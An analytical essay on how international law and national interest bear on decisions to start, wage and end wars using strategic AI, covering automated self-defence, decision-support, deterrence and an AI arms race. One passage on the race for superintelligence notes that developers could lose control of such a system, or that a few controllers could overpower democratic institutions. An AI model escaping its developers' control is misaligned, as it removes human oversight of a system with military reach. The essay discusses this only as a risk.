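# National interest and international law in decisions to start, wage and end wars fought with strategic AI

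## The three decisions, the rules that govern them, and where AI enters

International law limits when a state may use force against another, how the two sides may fight, and, much more loosely, when and on what terms they must stop. Governments accept these limits in treaties, but they also claim a right to do what their state's survival requires. Lawyers and political scientists have long argued over this conflict. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because governments use AI to judge threats and plan operations, and could let it respond to an attack without waiting for a person to decide.

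National interest here means what a government believes its state needs, and survival is the strongest such need. A government can be wrong, but it acts on what it believes.

Strategic AI means AI that states use in deciding whether to start a war, how far to escalate or when to stop. It also covers AI that can change a war's overall course. Governments have not agreed on a definition. Strategic AI differs from AI inside a single weapon, such as the software a drone uses to recognise a tank. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) criticises most research and diplomacy for concentrating on the battlefield and neglecting the "war-room". Some systems are hard to place in either category. Israel's Gospel system searches intelligence data and recommends buildings in Gaza for attack. Each recommendation concerns one target, but a system that supplies targets for a whole bombing campaign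 may well affect how the war goes.

### Starting a war

A head of government usually takes this decision with a small group of ministers, officers and advisers, and some constitutions also require a vote in parliament. The decision to use nuclear weapons can rest with one person, as in the United States, where the president alone may order it.

Lawyers call the rules on resort to force *jus ad bellum*. Their core is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which forbids member states to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter allows two exceptions. One is force that the Security Council authorises. The Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It may then authorise force if it considers sanctions and similar measures inadequate (Article 42). Such a decision needs nine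 of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of states to defend themselves, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs". The defending state must report its measures to the Council at once, and customary law requires its force to be necessary and proportionate. The right depends on an armed attack rather than a danger to the state's survival. A border assault can therefore justify force in reply even if no one expects it to bring down the state. A neighbour's steady rearmament does not justify force, though it may frighten a government far more. Whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent remains disputed.

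### Waging it

Once fighting begins, many more people make decisions. Political leaders set the aims and decide how far to escalate, and commanders choose targets and weapons within those limits. The law of armed conflict (*jus in bello*, also called international humanitarian law) binds all of them equally, whether their side is the aggressor or the victim of aggression.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, explains the basic rules in *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017). The rule of distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A civilian train that carries weapons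 can therefore become a target. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as firing missiles too inaccurate to aim at a particular target.

Under the proportionality rule, commanders may not attack a lawful target if they should expect the incidental harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Compliance depends on what the attacker could foresee before the attack. Proportionality in self-defence is a separate test that compares the whole military response with the purpose of repelling an attack, so a single strike can pass one test and fail the other.

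The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, to warn civilians where circumstances permit, and to hold back if the harm looks excessive. Defenders must, among other duties, keep military sites away from populated areas as far as possible.

All three rules appear in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), which lawyers call Additional Protocol I. According to an encyclopaedia article, *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States and Iran have signed it but not ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. The basic rules still bind these three states because they are also customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to.

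### Ending it

Far less law governs the end of a war. Political leaders decide when to stop, and unless one side collapses, leaders on both sides must agree. The UN Charter obliges members to settle their disputes peacefully (Article 2(3)), but it has no article on when a state at war must accept an offer to end the fighting. Under Article 40, the Security Council may call on the parties to comply with provisional measures, which can include a ceasefire, and members have agreed in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. But a permanent member that is at war can veto a binding demand to stop.

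Under Article 51, the right of self-defence lasts only "until the Security Council has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security". The international lawyer Marco Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, takes this to mean effective measures, so a resolution that does not stop the attack does not suspend the right.

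Proportionality also limits how long a state may fight in self-defence. Roscini adopts the view that a defending state may fight only until it has neutralised the attack. On this view, it is doubtful whether destroying the aggressor's entire armed forces or replacing its government could ever be proportionate. Yoram Dinstein, a leading authority on the law of war, argued instead that once self-defence takes the form of war, the defender may continue until the enemy is totally defeated. A country that has driven an invader back across the border could therefore march on the capital under Dinstein's view, but under the narrower one it must stop at the border unless it can reasonably foresee another attack. Other rules limit the peace terms that a victor may impose.

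### Two routes for AI

The rules above cover AI, although they were not written with it in mind. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the Charter's provisions on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly recalled that international law, including the Charter, applies to AI in the military domain.

Erskine and Miller describe two ways in which AI can enter the decision to go to war. In automated self-defence, a system detects an attack and responds with force without waiting for a person. At most, there is a human on the loop, who monitors the system and may stop it. A decision-support system gives predictions or recommendations to people who keep the formal decision. This leaves a human in the loop, so no action follows unless a person initiates or approves it.

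Israel's Iron Dome is an automated defence system that shoots down incoming rockets. Roscini lists it among autonomous systems already in use, with a limited form of AI that analyses threats, helps decide on interceptions and times the launches. Its interceptors destroy rockets in flight, so Iron Dome does not by itself bring Israel into a new war, though a system that struck back at where the rockets came from could.

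Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, thought this was most likely in cyber conflict, where attacks move too fast for people to follow. Most cyber defences they knew of only protected their own networks, but a state could program its system to disable the attacker's computers. The programmers would have to decide in advance how the system distinguishes an armed attack from a lesser intrusion, what response the law permits to each, and how to keep that response necessary and proportionate. If two states both ran such systems, they warned, the states could find themselves in an armed conflict without either immediately knowing it. An attacker could also route its operation through a third country's computers, causing the victim's system to hit the wrong state and draw it into the war.

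A human on the loop is a weak safeguard here, because the system's whole value is that it can respond before a person could. There is still a legal reason to have one, because the right of self-defence lapses if the Security Council takes effective measures, and Roscini points out that someone must then be able to interrupt the system.

The clearest case of AI decision-support is prediction. Silicon Valley contractors worked with US special forces on a tool to predict Taliban attacks, and Rhombus Power, a national security consultancy, has reportedly tested similar methods for anticipating an adversary's aggression. A government that feared an attack could also use such software to estimate how much damage would follow if it waited and the attack came, and how much it would cause if it struck first and no attack was coming. Deeks and colleagues expected such calculations, but also saw that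 the answers might be poor. There have been relatively few recognised armed attacks since 1945, which leaves little data for training such software, and a government that moves troops to a border may be bluffing.

The person in the loop may miss a poor answer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders will endorse recommendations they can neither understand nor audit. They also doubt that leaders will have only one system advising them. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, so a president could receive competing answers from several systems during a crisis.

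Some of the same researchers also see benefits. Roscini suggests that AI could help a government work out whether measures short of force would suffice, and estimate civilian harm before a strike. In Erskine's policy report *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI might help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognise that the other side is acting out of fear. They base this on theory and on thought experiments about past crises such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, so they show only that it is possible.

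Both routes extend beyond the decision to start a war. For instance, software that estimates whether an enemy will attack again is directly relevant to whether a defending state must stop fighting.

### What existed by January 2026

In *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (June 2024), Erskine and Miller judged that AI had only a "limited and indirect" effect on decisions to start wars. The effect came mainly through intelligence analysts, who used AI to collect and sift the material that eventually reached leaders. In January 2026 they still described more direct use as speculative, but also as "imminent and inevitable".

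AI had a larger role in waging wars. Besides the targeting systems in Gaza, Roscini describes a platform from the American company Palantir that Ukraine uses against Russia's invasion. It combines satellite, drone and ground reports into live maps of Russian troops, artillery and supply lines, flags threats and suggests courses of action. Software that would advise leaders directly on whether to go to war was still a prospect, as was an autonomous system whose own response would start one.

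The case that direct use of AI in these decisions is inevitable rests on the spread of AI through courts, medicine and aviation, on states' fear of falling behind their rivals, and on commercial pressure. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each arranged to supply their models for US defence and national security work. These are good reasons to expect direct use, but they do not show that it is happening. It could be happening unseen, since governments do not publish how they deliberate about war. In 2018 Deeks and colleagues suspected that machine learning informed decisions on force more than outsiders realised.

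### What "reconciled" could mean

People who say that national interest and international law can be reconciled may be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

International law is easiest to follow when it requires what the state's interest already favours. Bombing civilians, for example, will usually do little to stop an enemy's army, so a state that refrains gives up little. In such cases, compliance is weak evidence that the law influenced the state, which might have behaved the same way without it. AI can bring law and interest into conflict. A senior Pentagon official under President Obama argued that robots that had to wait for human permission would lose to enemy AI that did not. If that is right, a rule requiring human approval would put a state that follows it at a disadvantage when speed decides the outcome.

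A second possibility is that law and interest do conflict, but the law contains exceptions wide enough to let a state protect its survival. The obvious candidate is Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to rule out even the use of nuclear weapons when a state's survival is at stake. But the government that feels threatened is the first to judge whether an exception applies, often on secret intelligence, and if it can stretch the exception to cover any fear, the rule does little to constrain it.

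The most demanding claim is that the law binds a state even when obeying it harms the state's interests. In Roscini's example from the law of armed conflict, destroying a civilian object, perhaps an economic target that helps to pay for the aggressor's war, might be essential to repelling the attack. The law of self-defence alone could permit this, but the principle of distinction still forbids it. On paper, then, the law sometimes requires a state to fight less effectively than it could. The legal text cannot show us whether leaders obey when they believe that keeping a rule could lose them the war or the state.

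The evidence on these questions is of very different kinds. Legal texts and judgments establish which exceptions exist and how wide they are, while theories of state behaviour suggest why a government would or would not stay within them. A declared policy is a government's public statement of what it will or will not do. The government can change it and no court enforces it, so votes and treaty talks, where the same promise might become an obligation, are a stricter test of a state's intentions. History shows how leaders treated earlier limits under pressure, though mostly without AI. Experiments can put AI models and people into simulated crises, but the participants don't face the stakes of a real war. The 2026 war with Iran comes closest to combining real stakes with current technology, but it is a single war, and the governments that fought it control much of what outsiders can learn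 about their decisions.

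## Theories of whether states obey law when survival is at stake

Political scientists and lawyers disagree about what a government does when it believes that obeying a legal rule could lead to defeat or the end of the state. Realists expect it to break the rule. Their critics mostly admit that this happens, but they think the rule still affects how the government acts and the consequences it faces afterwards. Much of the disagreement is about how much leaders in danger care about the future.

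### Realism and the record of ordinary compliance

Realism explains what states do by their power and their need for security. Hans Morgenthau, who did much to establish it in American universities, argued in *Politics Among Nations* (1948 and later editions) that statesmen think in terms of interest, which he defined as power. He thought states had kept most rules of international law most of the time, usually without compulsion, because rules on matters such as diplomatic privileges suit everyone. But he thought that for a smaller group of rules, those that affect how strong a state is compared with its rivals, power decides whether governments comply and whether anyone punishes them if they don't.

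John Mearsheimer gives a starker version in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argues that no authority stands above states, great powers can hurt one another, and no government can be certain what another intends, so a state that wants to survive must rely on its own strength. Dill (2023), in *Threats to state survival as emergencies in international law*, quotes his image of a state in trouble that can't dial 911 because nobody is there to answer. On this view, a government loses little by signing a treaty that limits force, since it can drop the treaty when its survival is in question.

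The American lawyer Louis Henkin replied in *How Nations Behave* (1968) that almost all states keep almost all their obligations almost all of the time. Officials follow rules out of habit, and a government that breaks its word finds the next agreement harder to get. In *Reflections on War and Peace, Collective Security, and the Snapping Hounds* (1976), Dean Rusk, US Secretary of State from 1961 to 1969, counted more than 5,000 American treaties and agreements and estimated that questions of compliance came up over about one per cent of them in a given year. He said that officials no more needed to consult a lawyer on many legal points than a driver does at a traffic light.

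The thousands of agreements that governments keep in ordinary times answer people who think international law is empty, but Morgenthau wasn't one of them. Those agreements are weak evidence about the few decisions in which a government fears for the state. Rusk himself conceded that law had failed to restrain force, where the world most needed it. Henkin also defended the rule against force, objecting in 1971 that critics who pronounced Article 2(4) of the UN Charter dead were looking only at its failures. His objection is reasonable, since wars that governments decided against leave little trace. But the same lack of evidence makes it impossible to show that the law prevented those wars.

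### Acheson and the missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval "quarantine" to keep further weapons out. Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, told the American Society of International Law the next year that its members were wasting their time debating whether the quarantine was legal. He argued that the "survival of states is not a matter of law". The United States had acted to preserve its pre-eminent power, he said, and law "simply does not deal with such questions of ultimate power".

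Schachter (1989), *Self-Defense and the Rule of Law*, reports that nobody in the audience supported him. The international lawyer Myres McDougal thought the Cuban missile crisis had proved the opposite. McDougal (1963), *The Soviet-Cuban Quarantine and Self-Defense*, concluded that free peoples do not have to choose between the restraints of international law and their own survival. This conclusion depended on a broad reading of the right of self-defence, because Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an armed attack and the Soviet Union had not attacked anyone from Cuba.

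MacChesney (1963), in *Some Comments on the "Quarantine" of Cuba*, defended the broad reading on the practical ground that states will react to threats to their survival whatever the law says, so a rule that forbids every such reaction leaves them acting "outside or above the law". It is hard to know where this reasoning should stop. *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, an article in the Houston Law Review, argues that the strongest states have repeatedly used self-defence to justify what they wanted to do, and that the rule has grown more permissive as a result. If lawyers adjust the rule whenever a powerful state wants to do more than it allows, the rule no longer limits that state, and only for that reason do law and survival never conflict.

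It also matters whose survival counts. Cuba had faced an American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs the year before the missile crisis, and could say that it needed the missiles. The French political thinker Raymond Aron, in The New Republic's *Raymond Aron's "International Law"*, replied that a realistic international law could not give small nations a right to acquire missile bases and upset the balance of terror. His view is close to Acheson's, but he presents it as a claim about what the law can allow.

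Harold Koh's *Why Do Nations Obey International Law?* (1997) offers a better answer to Acheson. It describes how governments, courts and private groups argue over what a rule means until the rule becomes part of a state's own statutes, procedures and professional training. Officials then follow the rule because doing so is their institution's normal practice. If Koh is right, a rule can influence an emergency decision even if no leader asks whether to obey international law.

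The Cuban missile crisis gives some support to the idea that law influences states even when survival is at stake. Weeks beforehand, the Department of Justice's *Authority Under International Law to Take Action* (1962) advised that the United States could take "relatively extreme measures" against Soviet missile bases in Cuba, but must first go to its collective security organisations, if there was time, and use no more force than necessary. Kennedy rejected the air strike that Acheson favoured, and his government obtained the backing of the Organization of American States. Abram Chayes, then the State Department's legal adviser, later argued that law had influenced which options the government considered and which it chose.

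Bauer (2018), in *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis*, argues that during the Cuban missile crisis the president's side developed the policy options first, then called in the lawyers to clear them. As the Justice Department lawyer Nicholas Katzenbach left one meeting on the legal authority to act, Attorney General Robert Kennedy told him, "Remember now, you're working for me." The quarantine was also the more cautious choice, and a president afraid of nuclear war might have made it without any legal advice.

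Rusk thought law had helped in the Cuban missile crisis by persuading allies and many non-aligned countries to support Washington. He disagreed with Acheson, suggesting that in a nuclear world the survival of nations "may depend upon law". But he admitted that the Americans had time to use law only because they never saw a missile on a launcher with its warhead fitted. If they had, he could not say what Kennedy would have decided, and Acheson might have been right. So even on Rusk's account, law needs time to work, and a government may not have that time if AI speeds up a crisis.

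### Self-interest and exclusion

Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, two American law professors, offer a simpler explanation for the habitual compliance Henkin described. They argue in *The Limits of International Law* (2005) that states mostly comply because it serves their interests, and that a sense of legal obligation adds little. A state may never have wanted to do what the rule forbids, a strong state may force a weak one to comply, or both sides may simply need a common standard, such as an agreed border. Two rivals may also hold back because each expects the other to retaliate. Schachter too stressed that states have a rational self-interest in restraining force, but he thought governments were also readier to obey rules they regarded as legitimate.

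Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro accept that interests matter but argue that law can change them. *Outcasting* (2011) describes how members of a legal order can enforce its rules without a world police force, by denying a rule-breaker the benefits of membership. For example, if a country breaks World Trade Organization rules and does not correct the breach, the injured country can obtain permission to raise tariffs against it. Their book *The Internationalists* (2017) applies the idea to war. Before the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as an instrument of policy, a conqueror could expect other states to recognise its title to the land it took, whereas now it can generally expect them to refuse.

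Goldsmith and Posner could correctly answer that this is self-interest again, but the interest exists because other states treat the act as a breach, so the law has made a difference. But exclusion works slowly. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and cut major Russian banks off from the SWIFT payments network, but Russia went on fighting. A government that expects the state to fall within weeks will care even less about penalties that build up over years.

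### Supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer grants part of Acheson's case. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he borrowed the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, who had argued in December 1939 that the letter of the law should not keep Britain out of neutral Norway's waters. He argues that a government may override even the rule against attacking civilians if the enslavement or massacre of a people, or another disaster far worse than ordinary defeat, is imminent and nothing else will prevent it.

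Churchill's own argument failed this test, because Britain was not yet near disaster. Walzer was willing to accept the bombing of German cities for a time after the fall of France in 1940, when Britain had hardly any other way to hurt Germany and a Nazi victory seemed likely. He thought the justification ended once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and the danger had receded; most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that.

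Walzer holds that a rule remains in force even when leaders override it. Leaders who order such attacks violate the rights of the people they kill, and are guilty even if they had no alternative. He saw a trace of this in Britain's reluctance after the war to honour Arthur Harris, who had run the bombing campaign. Walzer expects a government to keep its breach small, end it when the danger passes, and answer for it later. If survival lies outside the law altogether, as Acheson held, a government has no reason to do any of this.

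Dill writes that many constitutional theorists would allow a government to act beyond ordinary law when the whole community is in danger, but only to save the community and return to the rule of law. Dill argues that international law treats threatened states partly in this way, and sees this as a sign of weakness, because an international order that could reliably enforce its rules would not need to make the concession.

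Walzer's test also has a practical problem, because the government in danger decides whether it is met. If a prediction system estimated an 80 per cent chance of invasion within a week, a leader might take that as proof of imminence, but Walzer's two conditions include no standard for how far to trust the estimate.

### How much the future has to matter

Goldsmith and Posner explain restraint between rivals with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two states each choose whether to hold back or strike. If both hold back, each receives R, the reward. If only one strikes, it receives T, the temptation, and its victim receives S, the sucker's payoff. If both strike, each receives P, the punishment. Because T > R > P > S, a state in a single round does better by striking whatever the other does, even though both do better if both hold back than if both strike.

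Repetition can change this. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on the future: a payoff in the next round counts for δ times the same payoff now, one in the round after that for δ², and so on. Suppose each state holds back until the other strikes, and from then on always strikes. A state that keeps holding back receives

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A state that strikes receives T once and P in every later round, which is worth

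T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) and rearranging shows that holding back is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what the state gains today by striking. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount the state loses in each later round. S does not appear in the fraction because neither total includes a round in which this state is the victim. S can be −5 in all the cases below.

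| Case | T | R | P | Lowest δ at which restraint holds | Choice of a state with δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | Holds back (7.5 against 6.5) |
| AI raises the gain from striking first | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | Strikes (7.5 against 10.5) |
| AI makes mutual war worse | 5 | 3 | −3 | 0.25 | Holds back (7.5 against 0.5) |

The numbers are invented, but they show whether each change raises or lowers the threshold. AI that could locate most of an enemy's missile launchers would raise T. If both sides had automated forces that kept hitting back after their commanders were dead, P would fall. The same technology might do both, and with T at 9 and P at −3 the threshold is still 0.5. Assessing AI's effect on the threshold therefore requires examining how it changes the war that follows a first strike, as well as whether it makes that strike more tempting.

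The weight a government gives the future depends on its patience and on the chance that there will be another round. Suppose a government would value the next round at 0.9 if it were sure of surviving. If it thinks it has two chances in three of surviving, the weight is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. If it thinks the chance is one in two, the weight is 0.45, and restraint fails even in the starting case, without any effect from AI. This is why doubts about survival are so dangerous for rules that depend on reciprocity. Rusk made the same point when he warned of leaders who are driven into a corner and "lose all stake in the future".

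The model can also include Hathaway and Shapiro's exclusion. Suppose AI has raised T to 9, and other states respond to a first strike by cutting the attacker off, which lowers its payoff in each later round from 1 to −1. The threshold then falls from 0.75 to 0.6. The state in the table would now be indifferent between striking and holding back, but a slightly more frightened state would still strike.

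The model assumes that punishment lasts forever. If the two states fought for only one round and then reconciled, the threshold in the starting case would be 1, and no state with any doubt about the future would hold back. The model also assumes that the victim can retaliate, though a first strike may be attractive because it would prevent retaliation. It treats the chance of survival as the same whatever the state does, whereas leaders who strike first often believe they are improving that chance. Finally, destruction ends the payoffs and so counts as zero, though a realist state would rank it below every other outcome.

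The model also assumes that each side sees exactly what the other has done, so it leaves out false alarms and cyberattacks of uncertain origin. The two sides cannot negotiate, although they can in the bargaining model of war. Finally, the model doesn't include law, so fear of retaliation produces restraint with or without a treaty. A legal rule might still help by settling which acts count as a strike and when outsiders should join the punishment, but the formula doesn't measure how much it would help.

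### AI inside the state

The repeated-game model treats each state as a single actor, whereas Koh's theory depends on what happens inside the state. Toni Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that AI could damage these internal processes, and they focus on decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons. In their account, a state internalizes norms of restraint partly by examining its past conduct and reforming itself. Their example is Britain's inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war, which found that the government had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful alternatives and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. Officials then revised how the government handles advice and makes decisions on national security.

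Erskine and Davis see several ways in which AI could weaken this ability to learn. New systems would reroute information and, at least for a while, break up the chains of command and accountability that reviewers rely on. An inquiry could find out what a system had recommended, but perhaps not why. Automation bias could become official procedure, for instance if a ministry shortened the time for checking predictions and eventually dropped the checks. And because these systems learn from past data, they could keep a state acting as it has before. Erskine and Davis call the overall result "institutional atrophy", a gradual loss of the capacity to learn.

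They present this as a risk for others to investigate and do not show it happening in any government. They also claim only that learning is necessary for a state to make a norm its own, not that it is sufficient, since a state can examine its conduct and decide not to change it. Even this claim depends on Koh being broadly right. If Goldsmith and Posner are right, a state that has learned nothing will still hold back when it fears retaliation.

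Past data could also have the opposite effect, because a system trained on decades in which a country avoided war might steer its leaders towards caution. The argument about opacity seems stronger, since an inquiry can ask a minister why he believed a piece of intelligence but may get nothing useful from a model's output. Still, Britain's inquiry reported 13 years after the invasion. Losing such lessons would do harm mainly in later wars, so the argument is less useful for predicting whether a frightened government will obey the law in the crisis it faces.

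### AI and deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is the realists' best case for restraint. Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of the late Cold War, argued that nuclear weapons make states careful because their leaders need only "easy calculations of what one country can do to another". In the repeated game, the payoff from mutual defection (P) is so terrible that almost any concern for the future is enough to keep states cooperating.

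*Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2025) argues that AI makes these calculations harder. It gives leaders less time to decide, and they may not be able to see how a system reached its advice. The system's data are also incomplete, because governments keep many nuclear near-misses secret. The main danger in this account is inadvertent escalation, which can happen even if no machine malfunctions. One side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as an escalation.

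Zatsepina adds that nuclear powers understand deterrence differently. The English word suggests a threat that discourages an attack. The Russian *sderzhivanie* is closer to restraining or holding back, and it can include acting first to limit an opponent. Russian doctrine also favors uncertainty about when and how the country would respond. A system built on Western assumptions might mistake a Russian move meant as restraint for preparation to attack, and a Russian system could make the opposite mistake.

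Zatsepina works from doctrine and official statements, and makes no claim about how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear decision-making. Zatsepina also considers ways AI could help, such as detecting attacks more reliably and improving verification of arms control, but discounts them because they require transparency and trust that the nuclear powers lack. That may be too quick, since a state can improve its own warning system without trusting other states.

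People have also misread each other without AI. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. The episode supports Zatsepina's worry about machines, but it also shows that AI should be compared with the flawed systems states already had. The argument does establish that deterrence needs more than a terrible P. Each side must also recognise when the other is holding back, which the simple repeated game assumes they can do.

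### Whether survival favours a race

Some advocates of American AI dominance use realist reasoning to argue for a race. They say the United States must build artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, before China does, because whoever builds it first will have a decisive military advantage. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with the stated goal of building artificial general intelligence, a less extreme target than superintelligence.

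Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the realist premises but draw the opposite conclusion, that a state that cares above all about survival should prefer that nobody races to build superintelligence. They argue that if superintelligence could let a state defeat a nuclear power, rivals would have reason to attack that state's project before it was finished. Only a very sudden leap in capability could give such an advantage, because rivals would match or interrupt a slow one. Developers are also most likely to lose control during a sudden leap. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

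Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Because T (2) is now lower than R (10), holding back no longer depends on states valuing future payoffs. It depends on how far each state trusts the other. If q is the probability that the other side holds back, the expected payoff is 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

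That low figure depends on the payoffs Katzke and Futerman chose. They make being left behind only 1 point worse than a mutual race, although they say that a realist state would regard being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If being left behind is set at −50 and the other payoffs stay the same, the required trust rises to about 86 per cent. If a mutual race is then set at −40, nearly as bad, the required trust falls to about 56 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends on leaders believing that a race would be almost as disastrous as losing one, which many advocates of racing don't believe.

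In the paper's example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it, with results just as bad for the United States. A state that cares only about its survival will then go ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the risk of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman think inspection could achieve this because the data centres would be too large to hide, though they accept that new methods of spreading the work across many sites could make inspection harder.

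The need to survive can thus give states a reason to agree not to race, provided that each side can check on the other. Without such an agreement, a government convinced that a rival's data centre will soon end its independence has, in realist terms, every reason to bomb it. The law does not allow this, because building a data centre is not an armed attack.

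## What the law concedes to a state fighting for survival

International law does make some allowance for states in mortal danger. The most disputed allowance comes from a court opinion about nuclear weapons.

### The 1996 nuclear weapons opinion

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The International Court of Justice (1996) replied with an advisory opinion, which carries authority but does not bind states. By eleven votes to three, the judges found no complete ban on nuclear weapons in treaties or custom. They agreed unanimously that any use must both meet the requirements of self-defence and comply with the law of armed conflict.

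The judges split seven to seven on the next paragraph, and the Court's President, Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria, carried it with his casting vote. In it, the Court found that using nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's "very survival" was at stake. The Court pointed to every state's right to survival and to the policy of deterrence that many states had followed for years. It also noted that nuclear powers had attached reservations to their promises not to use the weapons.

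The seven judges who voted against the paragraph had different reasons. Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma had also voted against the finding that no complete ban exists, so *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* calls the narrow majority misleading. Vice-President Stephen Schwebel, an American, dissented for the opposite reason. According to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a summary of the opinion and of the judges' separate views, he thought events had shown that the threat or use of nuclear weapons was lawful in extraordinary circumstances. He complained that the Court had examined the law for months only to discover "that there is none".

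Even the judges who voted for the paragraph disagreed about its meaning. Bedjaoui, who cast the deciding vote, insisted in *Declaration of President Bedjaoui* that the Court had recorded a legal uncertainty and had not opened the way to lawful use of nuclear weapons. In his view, a state fighting for survival must still obey the basic rules of humanitarian law. Carl-August Fleischhauer, the German judge, thought that humanitarian law and the right of self-defence had equal rank. He would have allowed nuclear weapons as a last resort for a state whose existence was in danger, though only within an extremely narrow margin.

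Gilbert Guillaume of France voted against the paragraph but drew the most permissive conclusion from it. He reasoned that if the law gives no guidance in such a case, states remain free to act as they think fit. That comes close to Acheson's view that survival is not a matter of law. But the Court said only that it could not decide, which is different from finding that states are free. It attributed its doubt to the facts before it as well as to the state of the law. None of the governments defending limited nuclear use had specified when it would be justified or shown that it would not escalate.

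Burroughs (2026), in *Remarks of John Burroughs*, thinks the Court's majority was not ready to condemn the policy of deterring nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. He works for a group that opposes these weapons, but the opinion supports his explanation, since the Court cites deterrence as a reason for its hesitation.

The concession applies only to self-defence, so a state that starts an illegal war and begins to lose cannot rely on the danger it has brought on itself. The Court did not define "survival". A government may well treat its own fall as the end of the state, but Iraq remained a state after the 2003 invasion removed its government. The wording is broad in one respect, because the final paragraph refers to the survival of "a State", which could include an ally.

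A government might try to extend the concession to an AI system it regarded as its last defence. The Court held that the law of armed conflict covers all weapons, including future ones, so such a system would have to comply with it. But the Court's doubt rested partly on decades of declared nuclear policy and on reservations that other treaty parties had not objected to, and no comparable practice exists for AI.

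### The *Caroline* and the meaning of "imminent"

The nuclear opinion concerns how a state may defend itself, while an older dispute concerns when it may begin. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels against British rule. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

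Lawyers still use Webster's words as a test for striking first. He wrote them as one party to a dispute, long before the Charter restricted self-defence to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take that phrase literally. Others reply that the Charter calls self-defence an "inherent" right and so preserves an older right to strike first against an imminent attack.

Roscini distinguishes cases by the timing of the attack. Once an attack has started, the victim may respond even before any damage occurs, for example while missiles are in flight. If an attack is merely possible, neither the Charter nor the practice of states supports using force. The dispute is over attacks that are imminent but have not begun. Roscini does not settle whether a state has a right to use force in such cases, but argues that any such right would require the attack to be unavoidable and so close that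 there is no time to try anything else.

Some lawyers prefer a looser test, under which a state may act at its last chance to stop an attack, even if the attack is some way off. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that governments weigh the probability of an attack, its likely scale and the likelihood of a later opportunity to prevent it. He was writing about armed groups, but lawyers have made similar arguments about states, and the 2026 war with Iran revived the disagreement.

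### Necessity as an excuse

Self-defence makes force lawful, but a state could instead admit that it broke a rule and plead that it had no choice. Germany's Chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did this in August 1914 when German troops entered neutral Belgium. He told parliament that the invasion violated international law, that necessity knows no law, and that Germany would make good the wrong once it had achieved its military aims.

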